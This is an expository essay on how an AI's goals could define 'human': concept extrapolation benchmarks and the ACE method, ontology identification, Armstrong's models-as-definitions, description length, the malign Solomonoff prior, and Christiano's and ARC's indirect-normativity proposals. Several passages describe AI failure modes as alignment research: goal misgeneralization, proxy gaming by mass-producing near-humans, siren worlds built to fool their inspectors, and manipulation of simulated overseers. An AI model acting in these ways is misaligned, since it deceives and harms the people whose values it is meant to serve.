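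Making Abraham Lincoln count as a bird takes more work. Hybrids of birds and humans would connect the two categories, but Lincoln would still be obviously close to apes and other mammals. So the engineers also create hybrids between lizards and every mammal except humans. Having lizard hybrids then becomes a normal feature of mammals that humans lack. The natural boundary now runs between mammal-lizards and bird-humans, and Lincoln falls among the bird-humans even though he hasn't changed.

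Defining birds by descent avoids some of this problem. Penguins would still be birds, because panguens descend from them and not the other way round. Panguens are harder to classify, because they descend from both birds and mammals.

Armstrong's answer is concept extrapolation, which means extending a learned concept to situations where the features that used to mark it no longer occur together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the remedy for "model splintering", which happens when the features or concepts an AI relies on shift as the world changes.

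Armstrong gave several examples in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). The concept of energy had one clear successor when physics moved from Newton's theory to relativity. The everyday concept of temperature has two successors, the quantity that physicists measure and the feeling of warmth. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend because there is a wide gap between humans and other animals. Some of the fiercest disputes are about embryos and fetuses, where the boundary is unclear. Human rights would be much harder to apply if large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive.

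Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong was working on the problem, published a public test based on a simple case in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* (2022). In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has "SAD". A classifier trained on them could learn to read either the expressions or the text, because the labels fit both equally well. It is then tested on a smiling face with "SAD" written across it, where the two methods give different answers.

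The system has to produce two classifiers, one for facial expressions and one for text, but it doesn't have to guess which concept its designers meant. A person can choose between the classifiers by labelling a single image in which the word and the face conflict. To help it separate the concepts, the system also receives unlabelled images, some of which contain this conflict. The task gets harder as the proportion of conflicting images, called the "mix rate", falls.

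Aligned AI scored each system on images in which all four combinations of face and word were equally common. Two classifiers that both learned to read text would score 75%, since one would always be right and the other would be right half the time. Aligned AI's best score was 92.5%, at a mix rate of 10%, and its average for mix rates from 0% to 30% was 90.3%.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published a full method three years later. ACE stands for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". It trains two classifiers together, and both must get the labelled images right. For each unlabelled image, it then calculates how likely the two are to disagree:

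chance that A answers "sad" and B answers "happy" = p(A answers "sad") × p(B answers "happy")

If classifier A gives "sad" a probability of 0.7 and classifier B gives "happy" a probability of 0.6, ACE multiplies them to get 0.42. It also multiplies A's probability for "happy" by B's probability for "sad". ACE then picks the images with the highest products, trains the classifiers to disagree about them more confidently, and repeats the process. Through this repetition, a small initial difference between the classifiers can grow into two distinct concepts.

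The user has to tell ACE the minimum proportion of images on which the concepts conflict. With 1,000 unlabelled images and a minimum of 10%, split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement, ACE would pick 50 images of each kind. The classifiers are free to agree on the rest. Earlier methods made stronger assumptions. DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), works best when the concepts conflict on about half of the images, and D-BAT works best when they conflict on all of them.

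Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six collections of images and text in which two concepts always went together in the labelled examples. ACE did best when the user's minimum was correct and close to the true mix rate, and did poorly when the minimum was too high. They also used Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. Here a few labelled examples break the pattern. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the methods had labels only for the type of bird:

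| Method | Type of bird | Background | Type of bird, in the hardest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |

ACE's main advantage over DivDis was that it learned the background as a separate concept, which nobody had labelled. ACE was only slightly better at identifying birds.

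Aligned AI has tried the approach on other problems too. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* describes a real classifier that made the same mistake as the one in the tank story, using the brightness of photographs to find tanks. A second classifier, trained to use a different feature, sorted the unlabelled photographs correctly. Another well-known test uses a video game in which agents learn to collect a coin that is always at the far right during training. Ordinary agents keep running to the right after someone moves the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), the company reported that an ACE agent had solved a simplified version of this test.

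These results show that a system can sometimes separate concepts that its labels did not distinguish. It is less clear how relevant they are to defining a human. One commenter argued that the 2022 benchmark was really a test of clustering. A program could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, match two of them to the labelled images, and get both classifiers by assigning the other two groups in each possible way. Aligned AI replied that it meant the benchmark as a toy model of a tool for monitoring systems in use, which would detect when features that used to occur together no longer did.

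The method also depends heavily on its unlabelled data. Armstrong told Filan that even an image of one zero above another contains hundreds of features, such as the upper left curve of each digit. The unlabelled images determine which of these features occur without the others, and so which are worth treating as separate concepts. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), which studied earlier methods of this type, found that the best learning algorithm depended on the unlabelled data. Using the second-best could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and generating more candidate concepts didn't solve the problem. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ACE's classifiers may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

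An AI told to make people happy needs to distinguish people who are happy from things that only look happy. The classifiers in the benchmark received only pictures, so even one that read faces perfectly would accept Yudkowsky's wired smiles. Armstrong expects an AI with a good model of the world to do better. If it learned from videos of happy people, the best-fitting concept would be "videos of happy people", but "happy people" would fit nearly as well and would be much easier to find than something unrelated, such as the movements of Jupiter's moons. He told Filan that he believed this strongly but had not proved it.

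Filan raised a more general difficulty. The record of Bitcoin transactions keeps getting longer, so the world is always new in at least one respect, and any concept could reverse when the record reaches a certain length. Armstrong replied that an AI should ignore such reversals unless something in people's behaviour points to one, just as scientists ignore the possibility that a law of nature will flip on an arbitrary date.

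When several extensions remain plausible, Armstrong suggests combining them cautiously, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one outcome scores 100 on the first interpretation of happiness and 1 on the second, while another scores 50 on both. Adding the raw scores favours the first outcome, by 101 to 100, but adding their natural logarithms favours the second, by 7.8 to 4.6. An AI using logarithms would therefore have little reason to pursue an outcome that scored well on only one interpretation. Filan pointed out that this fails when two interpretations are exact opposites, because no outcome is good on both. Armstrong agreed, and called the rule a placeholder for a better method.

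Armstrong believes that current language models can't extend values reliably. In *Value generalisation 2: The missing hole in AIs' abilities* (2026), he divides the skill into noticing that a case is new in a way that matters, finding the concepts that bear on it, and weighing them. He thinks models are good only at the weighing. As a test, he retold the story of Diogenes and the plucked chicken to Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable, but described the chicken as a small, pale fellow who was too stupid to be human. The model answered that the fellow was clearly human, noted the resemblance to the original story, and suggested that Diogenes use a chicken instead.

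This is weak evidence, because Armstrong admits that people given the same description would probably make the same mistake. A commenter noted that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, whereas the model had only a few misleading words. Armstrong replies that people are often suspicious of a description and ask for more detail, and that AIs will increasingly face descriptions written to deceive them. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) proposes that a small research team work on all three parts of the skill.

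### Can any procedure guarantee the right answer?

Armstrong told Filan that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. Other researchers have asked whether a procedure could be guaranteed to work. They call the task "automated ontology identification", where an ontology is the set of concepts that a mind or a model uses to represent the world. The procedure would start with easy cases that people had labelled, find the matching concept inside a powerful AI's model of the world, and use it to judge cases that people can't.

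The guarantee has two parts. To be safe, the procedure must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may make the opposite mistake. To be useful, it must answer "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

A guarantee that extends only slightly beyond the examples could be enough to cover every case, because the procedure could use its own answers as new examples. Suppose that the true answer is "yes" in 1,000 cases, and that people can identify 400 of them. The procedure finds at least one more. Its "yes" is never wrong, so that answer is as good as a human label, and there are now at least 401 examples. Each further round adds at least one more, so after at most 600 rounds the procedure has found all 1,000, including cases that nobody understands. This assumes that at every stage someone can train a model that contains the information needed for the next step.

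The argument's proponents take this as a sign that the guarantee is impossible, because how to extend a concept often depends on what people want it for. They describe a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. An experienced foreign pilot then arrived without a local licence. The organisers could have extended their rule in several reasonable ways and had to choose one that suited their purposes.

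Their other example is a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would seem healthy but would starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To get both cases right, the procedure would have to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds, but its examples contained only factual answers about easy cases. Designers could tell the procedure to stop when a case is too strange, but it would still need to know which kinds of strangeness matter. The proponents conclude that a limited set of easy examples can't support such a guarantee, though they say they have no formal proof.

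Several commenters objected that repetition can't create information, so running the procedure 600 times won't settle the last case unless the first 400 labels were already enough to settle it. The proponents replied that they had described the repetition to show how much the guarantee would imply, not to recommend it. They also thought it possible in principle that each round just worked out a little more of what the original labels already implied.

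Another commenter thought the argument shifted partway through from questions with definite answers to cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. It may be reasonable to assume that a suitable model exists for every clear case. Assuming the same for the doubtful cases is a much bigger step, so it is not surprising that the argument reaches a strange conclusion.

The rounds might also continue forever without achieving much. An essay classifier could handle new cases in each round by learning to ignore one more blank space at the end of the text, yet learn nothing more about what essays mean. The proponents accepted that they might need a stronger requirement, such as solving a certain share of the remaining cases.

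Even a low error rate would break the chain. If each new label has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all the labels are correct is about 37% for 100 labels and 0.2% for 600. The proponents suggested training separate models on different kinds of sensor data and trusting only the answers on which they all agreed. A commenter replied that the models might still make the same mistakes, since their sensors all observe the same world. Linsefors's voters have a similar weakness, because agreement is much weaker evidence when the errors aren't independent.

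The proponents welcomed a suggestion to give up the guarantee. A system could assign less confidence to cases further from its examples, and give its own guesses less weight than human labels. No paradox arises, because uncertainty builds up with each step. But the mirror-image dog remains a problem, since a system that hadn't learned which features of dogs matter might rate it a very close match to a healthy dog.

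An AI might also avoid many of the hard cases. Someone who wants to be sure that nobody is burning in a volcano can aim for a world in which there is plainly nobody in it, without needing a rule that classifies every possible arrangement of molecules as a person or not a person. An AI could likewise answer "ambiguous" when unsure, and choose plans whose results are clear. This would help with things that don't exist yet, such as human-animal hybrids, because the AI could avoid creating them. It would help less with embryos or patients with severe brain damage, who already exist and whose treatment can't wait until everyone agrees on a definition.

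## Can a predictive model of people serve as the definition of a human?

A powerful AI that deals with people has to predict them, and predicting them well requires a better account of humans than anyone could write down. Armstrong expects a superintelligence to form a good concept of "human" because it needs to control humans, and a good concept of "happy" because it needs to talk to them convincingly. In March 2015 he suggested that one AI build a predictive model of people, which designers would then use to define humans in another AI's goal. This would fill a gap in Hibbard's 2001 proposal, where the AI might know exactly what people would call happy but its reward came from a cruder recogniser.

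Armstrong called the idea "models as definitions" and included it in a series that he indexed in *New(ish) AI control ideas*. He began the series by listing common reasons for rejecting such proposals, including that something is not well defined, that people can be manipulated and that unrestricted search is dangerous. He also advised designers to define what they want and then code it, rather than assume they will get it without that work. Models as definitions fits that advice poorly, because the definition comes as a by-product of prediction.

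### Football, real and simulated

Armstrong's example is football (soccer). A match in a stadium and a match in a computer game are physically very different, yet people call both football. Both have two teams of eleven players, a field divided into zones, and a ball that moves according to certain equations. A model could add such features until it covered both the real game and a good simulation. It would leave out fine details of the players' bodies but keep most of what people care about in the game.

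That model then becomes the definition. Designers can compare it with models of other candidates, such as a game in the street or one with extra players. Armstrong suggests measuring how much information it would take to turn one model into the other.

Armstrong's AI would learn its features from data, whereas people wrote the lists of features that failed in earlier examples. In older projects such as Cyc, people typed in the facts and relationships they thought important. Armstrong's AI keeps whatever helps it predict the game, so its model would include the usual number of fouls, the players' competitiveness and uncertainty about who will win. A match with a fixed result would fit the model badly, even if nobody had thought to write a rule against it.

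Armstrong would test the model by whether an AI using it could discuss any aspect of football with devoted fans, coach a team well enough to expect to win the World Cup, and write a successful football computer game. He preferred a stricter version, in which designers plug the model into a second AI that knows nothing about football and see whether that AI can do all three.

Passing these tests wouldn't make the model safe to use as a goal. Armstrong admits that an AI told to ensure a World Cup every four years would reshape the universe for its own purposes, then stage something that fitted the model with no humans around. He thinks this would still essentially be football. But people value football partly for the sake of the players and fans, and even a perfect definition of the game wouldn't protect them, so the AI also needs a model of humans.

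### Moving the model from one AI to another

The model of humans would cover their thoughts, emotions, weaknesses and social lives, the spread of personalities in the population, and how people see and change themselves. It should also include almost every definition of "human" that people use, since any of these might come up in a conversation the model has to predict. Armstrong's procedure has four main steps:

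1. Designers give one AI the goal of defining "human" in whatever way is most useful for accurate predictions. The AI keeps this definition in a separate module.
2. They safely switch that AI off.
3. People test the module and correct it, especially on unusual cases.
4. Designers plug the module into a second AI, which uses it as part of the definition of "human" in its goal.

People could also step in earlier, while the first AI was still running, and correct its assumptions until it could use the model to predict their next corrections.

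Switching off the first AI prevents it from adjusting the definition later, but doesn't remove anything it has already put in the module. In *Intelligence modules* (2015), Armstrong warned that a module for understanding language might turn out to be a complete general intelligence with a motive to understand language. A module might also work only inside the AI that built it. He took the idea of separate modules from Eric Drexler, who explored ways to safely access a superintelligence's problem-solving abilities in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015).

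Drexler's main safeguard was to require the shortest program that does the job, which leaves less room for anything extra. Armstrong suggested that designers also introduce noise and small bugs to check that the module doesn't depend on one exact setting. They could also imagine giving the module to an AI with the opposite motivation and letting that AI change a limited number of bits. If those few changes would produce something powerful, the module contains more than it should.

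These safeguards depend on being able to separate a module from the rest of the AI. *The AI is the model* argues that designers usually shouldn't expect this for human values, because each part of a safe AI might make sense only in the context of the others. A model of how people behave may be easier to separate than a model of what is good for them, since designers can at least test its predictions in another AI.

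The corrections in step 3 have a different weakness. If people check 10,000 random cases and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the model is wrong in fewer than 3 in 10,000 cases of the same kind. But a system that searches for mistakes can find ones that random checks miss, as with the network trained on two spheres.

### Unusual cases and new physics

The proposal deals with unusual cases mainly by excluding them. If a footballer has strange artificial limbs that the model never included, the model's predictions get worse, so the AI classifies the match as "not football", or as similar to football but not quite the same. An AI with the goal of producing football would therefore stick to familiar matches.

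Excluding an unusual person from the definition could be a disaster, whereas excluding an unusual football match does very little harm. A model of everyone alive would include newborn babies and people with severe brain damage, but it might predict them less well than it predicts ordinary adults. A healthy adult who took up an entirely new way of life would also become harder to predict, and so less clearly human by this rule. The second AI would then have a reason to keep people predictable.

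Armstrong thinks the same caution would help the definition still work after a change in the AI's model of physics. Such a change can leave a goal undefined. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the example of an AI that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The AI then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. It can no longer work out which states of the world it should prefer.

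De Blanc's solution is to match states of the new model to states of the old one by how they behave, ignoring their names. In his test, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four locations, but it discovers that there are five. A program searches for a translation between the two maps that lets each one simulate the other. To predict a step on the new map, for example, it translates the agent's location to the old map, takes the step there and translates the result back. The program tries to make these predictions, and predictions of what the agent will see, as accurate as possible. The value of a new location is then:

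value of new location = sum of (probability that it matches an old location × value of that old location)

The first three columns below show de Blanc's best result from ten runs. The last column shows the same translation applied to a different goal, that of standing at the second location from the left.

| New location | Matching old location | Value if the goal is the right-hand end | Value if the goal is the second location |
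|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left-hand end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right-hand end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over unchanged because both maps have an obvious right-hand end. The other goal becomes imprecise because the new middle location has no single counterpart on the old map. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too demanding for large models.

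Armstrong's football model also relies on how things behave rather than what they are made of. Someone could define football using Newtonian physics and still get recognisable football in a world that obeys relativity. The model would rule out ball speeds high enough for the two theories to give noticeably different results, and no real ball moves that fast.

This is convincing for things that behave the same way under both theories, as footballs and human bodies do. It doesn't help with things that only a new theory makes possible, because the model excludes them. Armstrong later emphasized changing the goal along with the model more than he had before. He told Filan in 2022 that if an AI's model of the world changed while its goals stayed as first defined, things would go "hideously wrong". The module in his 2015 proposal is a fixed definition like this, protected only by its caution about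 unfamiliar cases.

### Too general or too specific

Armstrong's main concern was that a model might predict people well without picking out what is valuable about them. It might be too general, with a few simple statistical rules that many other things also satisfy. Or it might be so specific that it listed every living human with the position of every atom, and would stop fitting people as soon as they moved. The choice between a more general and a more specific model depends partly on description length, the number of bits needed to state a rule and its exceptions.

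Armstrong's remedy is to have the first AI build many models, with different requirements for detail, complexity and accuracy. Some would predict what a person is about to say, others what that person will decide to do with their life. Anything that at least one model classifies as human would count as human. He accepts that the second AI would waste some effort on things that aren't human, but doesn't consider this a disaster.

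Counting something as human if any model accepts it protects real people from being left out, because every model would have to miss them. But it also makes non-humans more likely to be accepted. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of accepting Armstrong's smiling toy robot, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts it is about 10% with ten models and about 63% with 100.

How much this matters depends on the second AI's goal. If the AI only has to protect the humans it finds, a few toy robots mistaken for humans would use up a few resources. If it has to create as many happy humans as possible, it will look for whatever takes the fewest resources to make and still counts as human under any model, so what it makes will depend on the most general model. Even if the AI shared resources equally, eight billion people would get only about 0.1% of the total if eight trillion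 toy robots also counted as human. Armstrong's remedy therefore needs a goal that doesn't reward the AI for making more humans.

He made one exception to his claim that mistakes would only be wasteful, for a model that treats some of what real people are or do as positively bad. *Indifferent vs false-friendly AIs*, posted the day before, compares AIs that don't care about people with AIs that have nearly the right values, and suggests that a flawed design could be more dangerous the closer it comes to being right. An AI that cares only about paperclips might agree to leave humanity a galaxy, since it would lose only resources. An AI that wants to keep humans safe might prefer them lobotomised in bunkers, on medical drips, and would object to free people living happily anywhere because they would be in danger.

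A commenter hoped that many such AIs, each protecting something different, such as safety, freedom or fun, might reach a tolerable compromise. Someone predicted in reply that the AIs would agree on the bunkers and keep a small part of each brain running to make repeated choices that technically counted as freedom. Adding more models has the same limitation, because together they may cover everything people care about without capturing how those things fit together in a life.

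### People kept as they are

A model of everyone alive today covers only a small part of the range of people who could exist. Because it includes some people with severe brain damage, an AI might simplify everyone until they resembled these examples. To prevent this, Armstrong would require the AI to preserve today's range of cultures and types of mind. He recognised that this requirement would make the world even harder to change.

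The restriction might last a very long time, since *AGI and Lock-in*, from Forethought, argues that artificial general intelligence could make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of values for at least millions of years. People fixed at one stage might also miss much of what they would later have valued. In one of the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's imagined memoirs, humans remain at one stage and never develop science.

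Armstrong suggests naming the features that the AI may change, such as political beliefs, parts of culture, death rates and where people live, including whether they live on a planet. He prefers to let each feature vary within limits rather than freely. For example, reducing the probability of sadness seems less risky than removing sadness.

Limits would slow down some mistakes, but someone has to choose the features and the limits, which brings back the written list that the model was meant to replace. The baseline also matters. If the AI may halve sadness each year from the previous year's level, only about 0.1% of it will remain after ten years. Measuring against a fixed date would prevent this, but would hold everyone to what people were like on that date.

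In later work on model splintering, Armstrong considered penalising an AI for any departure from the features of its training examples, then exempting some features by hand. He thought the penalty without exemptions was almost certainly too restrictive to use. Time is a feature, so the AI would be penalised merely for acting after its training ended. But each feature that designers exempt gives the AI another way to go wrong.

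Values that people rarely get to exercise are a further difficulty. For example, someone could argue that present technology and society allow nobody anything close to true freedom. If so, an AI that kept people within the model might improve both without ever making anyone freer than people are today. Armstrong suggests giving the AI separate models of values such as freedom, which people could assess and allow to change in certain directions. This would help only with values the designers remembered to include.

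He also suggests letting the modelled people decide. The AI would show them an enhanced human, and they might agree that it was still a moral agent. This avoids a fixed list and suits the model, which was built partly to predict such judgements. However, the AI could manipulate the modelled people, or show them something that only looked human.

The danger exists even if the AI doesn't set out to deceive anyone. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* begins with an evil AI that designs future worlds to seduce the people who inspect them, but uses this example only to show that such worlds can exist. Any unconstrained search through possible futures might find one. Modelled people would be more reliable if they judged a small number of options that the AI hadn't chosen for their appeal.

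### Recognising people and predicting them

One commenter objected to using a model as a definition. The commenter argued that a model is an imperfect approximation that more information can improve, and that it should give a probability that something is human, with known rates of false positives and false negatives. A definition is fixed, so adopting a model as one means declaring it correct and giving up the chance to improve it. Armstrong replied that people are failing to define "human" anyway, and that an AI's excellent model would probably be better than any definition they have written. He added that a model has the advantage of staying the same in different environments, real or virtual.

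Armstrong's answer justifies starting from the model, but it doesn't justify keeping the model fixed. Designers could keep the model's probabilities, so that something with a 90% chance of being human counted as 0.9 of a person. This would treat people whose classification is uncertain more fairly than a simple yes or no. But an AI designed to maximize the number of humans could then make a billion objects that each had a 1% chance of being human, and get the same score as for making ten million people.

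Another commenter objected that recognising humans seems easier than predicting them, so Armstrong was assuming the solution to a hard problem to solve an easy one. The commenter preferred to define humans by descent from people alive today. Predicting people is hard, and Stafford, in *Predicting human behaviour*, doubts that language models will make it much easier. Armstrong replied that a superintelligent AI would be predicting people anyway, and that designers could equally use whatever method it had for identifying them.

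He also conceded that identifying people imperfectly is easier and safer than modelling them imperfectly. He thought the model is better only if it is thorough, because unexpected cases are then less likely to make it fail. Imperfect identification may be safer because an identifier only has to find people, whereas a model that serves as a definition also sets a standard for what they should be like. A face detector can find people while ignoring their sense of humour, but if a model used as the definition left out humour, an AI might remove it from people and still count them as human.

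The same commenter raised the problem of distribution shift, which Armstrong didn't answer separately. His rule that badly predicted things don't count as human is a partial answer, but it works only if the AI can tell that its predictions have become unreliable. Things that don't exist yet have no behaviour to check the predictions against.

Armstrong called the rough kind of identification a "crude measure". *Crude measures*, which he posted two days after the proposal, defines a crude measure as a method that works only because of features of the world that nobody has fully specified. For example, the politicians who started the atomic bomb project didn't understand nuclear physics, but they got a bomb by giving scientists money, resources and administrators. The same policy would have failed twenty years earlier, and a similar but smaller German effort did fail. Recognising humans by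 their faces is also crude, since it works only while almost everything with a human face is a human.

Crude measures fail mainly when an AI pushes them to an extreme. Armstrong's suggestion is to generate many possible utility functions, about as complex as human values, without using the crude measure. Designers then estimate how each one would score on the measure if an AI maximised it. With μ for the measure and M(u) for an AI that maximises utility function u, they pick any u for which:

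E(μ | M(u)) is just above a chosen threshold

Here E is the expected score. If μ is approval by simulated people, the threshold might be the score they would honestly give to a future about as good as anyone expects. A future that scored far higher would be suspicious, because it might have been optimised to fool them.

A threshold removes the pressure towards extremes, but harmful utility functions can also score just above it. If ten good ones and 1,000 harmful ones do, a random choice among them will be good about 1% of the time. Armstrong recommends using several measures and choosing a utility function that scores reasonably on all of them. If all the good ones but only 1% of the harmful ones pass each added measure, a second measure raises the chance of a good choice to 50%, and a third raises it to 99%. As with Linsefors's voters, these figures hold only if the mistakes are independent,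 which is doubtful when every measure relies on the judgement of simulated people.

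## How short can a definition of a human be, and what does a short one leave out?

A compact definition is short enough for people to write down and check. A complete definition classifies every case as intended, including things that don't exist yet. "Featherless biped with broad nails" is compact, but the toy robot shows it is far from complete. Armstrong's predictive model might come closer to completeness, but nobody could read it through to check it. Several researchers have therefore looked for a short definition that gets the rest of its content from somewhere else.

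### Counting the bits

Description length includes a rule's exceptions, so it can be used to compare a short rule that needs many corrections with a long rule that needs few. It is measured in bits, and one bit answers one yes-or-no question. Picking out one object among 1,000,000 takes about 20 bits, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

Suppose that 10,000 of the million objects are human. A 100-bit rule misclassifies 50 objects, and an 800-bit rule misclassifies 5. A list of the humans could replace the rule. Naming them one at a time would take 200,000 bits, but their order doesn't matter, and leaving it out reduces the length to about 81,000 bits.

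| Definition | Bits for the rule | Bits for the exceptions or list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule | 100 | 50 × 20 = 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Long rule | 800 | 5 × 20 = 100 | 900 |
| Bare list | 0 | About 81,000 | About 81,000 |

The long rule needs fewer bits than the short one only because there are so many objects. If each rule's error rate stayed the same but there were 100,000 objects, the short rule would need about 180 bits and the long one more than 800. With ten million objects, the short rule would need about 11,700 bits and the long one about 2,000. The bare list takes many bits and, although it makes no mistakes about the million objects, it can't classify anything new, such as a baby born tomorrow.

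None of these totals measures how well a definition would classify objects that an AI might create. Suppose both rules would accept Armstrong's toy robot as human. There are no toy robots among the million objects, so the mistake adds nothing to either total. If an AI then built a million of them, listing them all as exceptions would take about 21 million bits, while a clause that excluded them might take 60. But somebody would have to know about the problem to add that clause, and nobody could find it from the original totals.

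The totals also don't reflect how much a mistake matters. An exception adds 20 bits whether the rule wrongly includes a mannequin or wrongly excludes a baby.

The length of a definition also depends on the language it is written in. The word "human" is enough for a listener who already has the concept, but in a programming language that provides only arithmetic, defining even "feather" might take a very long program. A definition can therefore be short if the AI can find the missing content elsewhere, for instance in a recording of a person or in concepts it already has.

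### When the shortest program contains too much

One way to define a person without describing them is to record their behaviour and search for the shortest program that reproduces the record. That program's length is the record's Kolmogorov complexity. Drexler's safeguard for modules used a similar idea. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) gives several reasons why the shortest program may not be a model of the person at all.

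The shortest definition might instead describe the whole universe. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, so describing it directly could take around 100 trillion bits, even at one bit per connection. If the universe is deterministic, and its laws and starting conditions fit into 10,000 bits, a short program could simulate it from the beginning and read off what happens where the person is. Picking out one cubic metre of the observable universe, at one second since the Big Bang, takes only about 330 bits. Even with further instructions for turning physical events into the recorded format, this program would be billions of times shorter than a description of the brain.

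The program would reproduce the record perfectly, but it would contain the person only as one part of the universe, along with every star and cat. It wouldn't identify which part was the person, so designers wouldn't know where to insert a new question to find out how the person would answer it. If physics involves genuine chance, the example is weaker, because the program would also have to list the outcomes of the random events that affected the record.

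The shortest program might also describe another agent that is simulating the person. If this agent had far more computing power than the person, it could predict what the person would say and control the result by changing their surroundings without the person noticing. Another hazard arises if the person follows timeless decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were also choosing for every accurate model of itself. The person might realise that others were trying to specify their behaviour, and act in a way that influenced the specification. Christiano thought that a different measure of simplicity might remove individual hazards, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

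Researchers have argued most about the simulating agent. The dispute concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every possible program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, argues that a lawful universe can take very few bits to specify. Conway's Game of Life, for example, has only a few rules for switching cells on a grid on and off, yet it produces very complicated patterns. Some universes this simple would probably contain intelligent beings, who could simulate people like us and alter the simulations to influence anyone predicting by this method.

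*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* compares the lengths of the two programs:

- **Real world:** laws of physics + starting conditions + pointer to the person's planet
- **Simulated world:** laws of physics + the simulators' starting conditions + pointer to the simulation

If the laws are the same and the other parts are about equally long, the predictor gives the two programs about equal weight. A trillion such simulations would then outweigh the real world by a trillion to one. The simulators' technology doesn't make the program longer, because it develops by itself from the starting conditions.

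The argument assumes a lot about the simulators. Their universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power to spare, and they must care about influencing other universes. *Changing my mind* accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that the problem probably doesn't arise in practice. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different doubt. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so beings inside a program could neither use it themselves nor simulate someone who did.

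A real system would have to use an approximation, such as considering only programs that finish within a time limit. The limit would probably exclude a simulation of the whole universe, which is extremely slow to run, and so favour programs that model the person directly. But designers would no longer be choosing the shortest program, and they would also have to choose the right time limit.

### Pointing at a particular person

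Although he had described these hazards, Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, wrote out a goal that uses a recording to point at a person. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for telling an AI how to find out what is good, rather than telling it what is good. The proposal goes roughly as follows:

1. Record what a particular person perceives and how they respond.
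2. Represent the person by the simplest model that fits the record.
3. Specify an imaginary environment where the modelled person can reflect for centuries, with powerful computers to help.
4. Use whatever they finally conclude as the AI's utility function.

*Indirect decision theory* reduces the central idea to one line, where w is a possible world:

U(w) = how good the person would judge w to be after ideal reflection

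The AI doesn't have to run this simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post critical of the proposal, compares the proposal to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That definition is short and picks out exactly one number, although nobody could count the primes. A mathematician can still estimate n, and an AI could similarly conclude that the person would be very unlikely to want the universe turned into paperclips. Christiano hoped that an AI as intelligent as its designers would understand what the proposal's definition was for, and would learn about its likely result by watching people or asking them.

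The definition is much shorter because it contains no list of values or theory of human nature. The recording may take up many gigabytes, but nobody has to compose it. The part that people must write and check might be a few pages.

The proposal assumes that the simplest model will be a model of the person, which the 2011 hazards put in doubt, and that the person will reflect well. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that designers must choose whose brain to model, from what point in that person's life, in what surroundings and for how long, and that each choice could change the result. For example, a designer might leave hunger out of the model because people are less generous when hungry, but knowing what hunger feels like is part of why people sympathise with those who have too little to eat.

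This objection would matter less if most people, given enough time, reached the same conclusions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* allows that a person's moral views might eventually stabilize, but doubts that the final views would always be the best ones. An AI that maximized a slightly wrong utility function could still produce a terrible world.

Christiano never considered the proposal an adequate solution. He offered it as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. He later said that the simplest-model step had mostly been superseded and had never really been necessary. He also came to worry that an AI might be capable enough to gain power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and that the imaginary person would live so differently from any real human that their conclusions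 might be bad or strange.

A newer version, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published, stays closer to real life. It relies on a solution to "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows. *How is ARC planning to use ELK* quotes the procedure:

1. A person uses the AI's honest answers to judge what would happen to them over the next 24 hours.
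2. They choose whom to trust with later judgements. This would usually be themselves a short time in the future, but could be someone wiser.
3. Each person they trust chooses in the same way, and so on through a long chain.
4. People late in the chain understand enough to judge the distant future, and today's person adopts their judgement.

Each step requires a small, fairly ordinary judgement, and the people in the chain live in the real world with an AI protecting them. Someone could still corrupt the chain. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ARC's report, imagines a person who watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant maker of paperclips. Five years later, they decide paperclips are wonderful, and nothing in between looks like manipulation. The report's tentative remedy is to consider many versions of the person, each of whom saw a different advertisement. Almost all of them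 would think a world of paperclips was bad, so the AI would ignore the one who disagreed.

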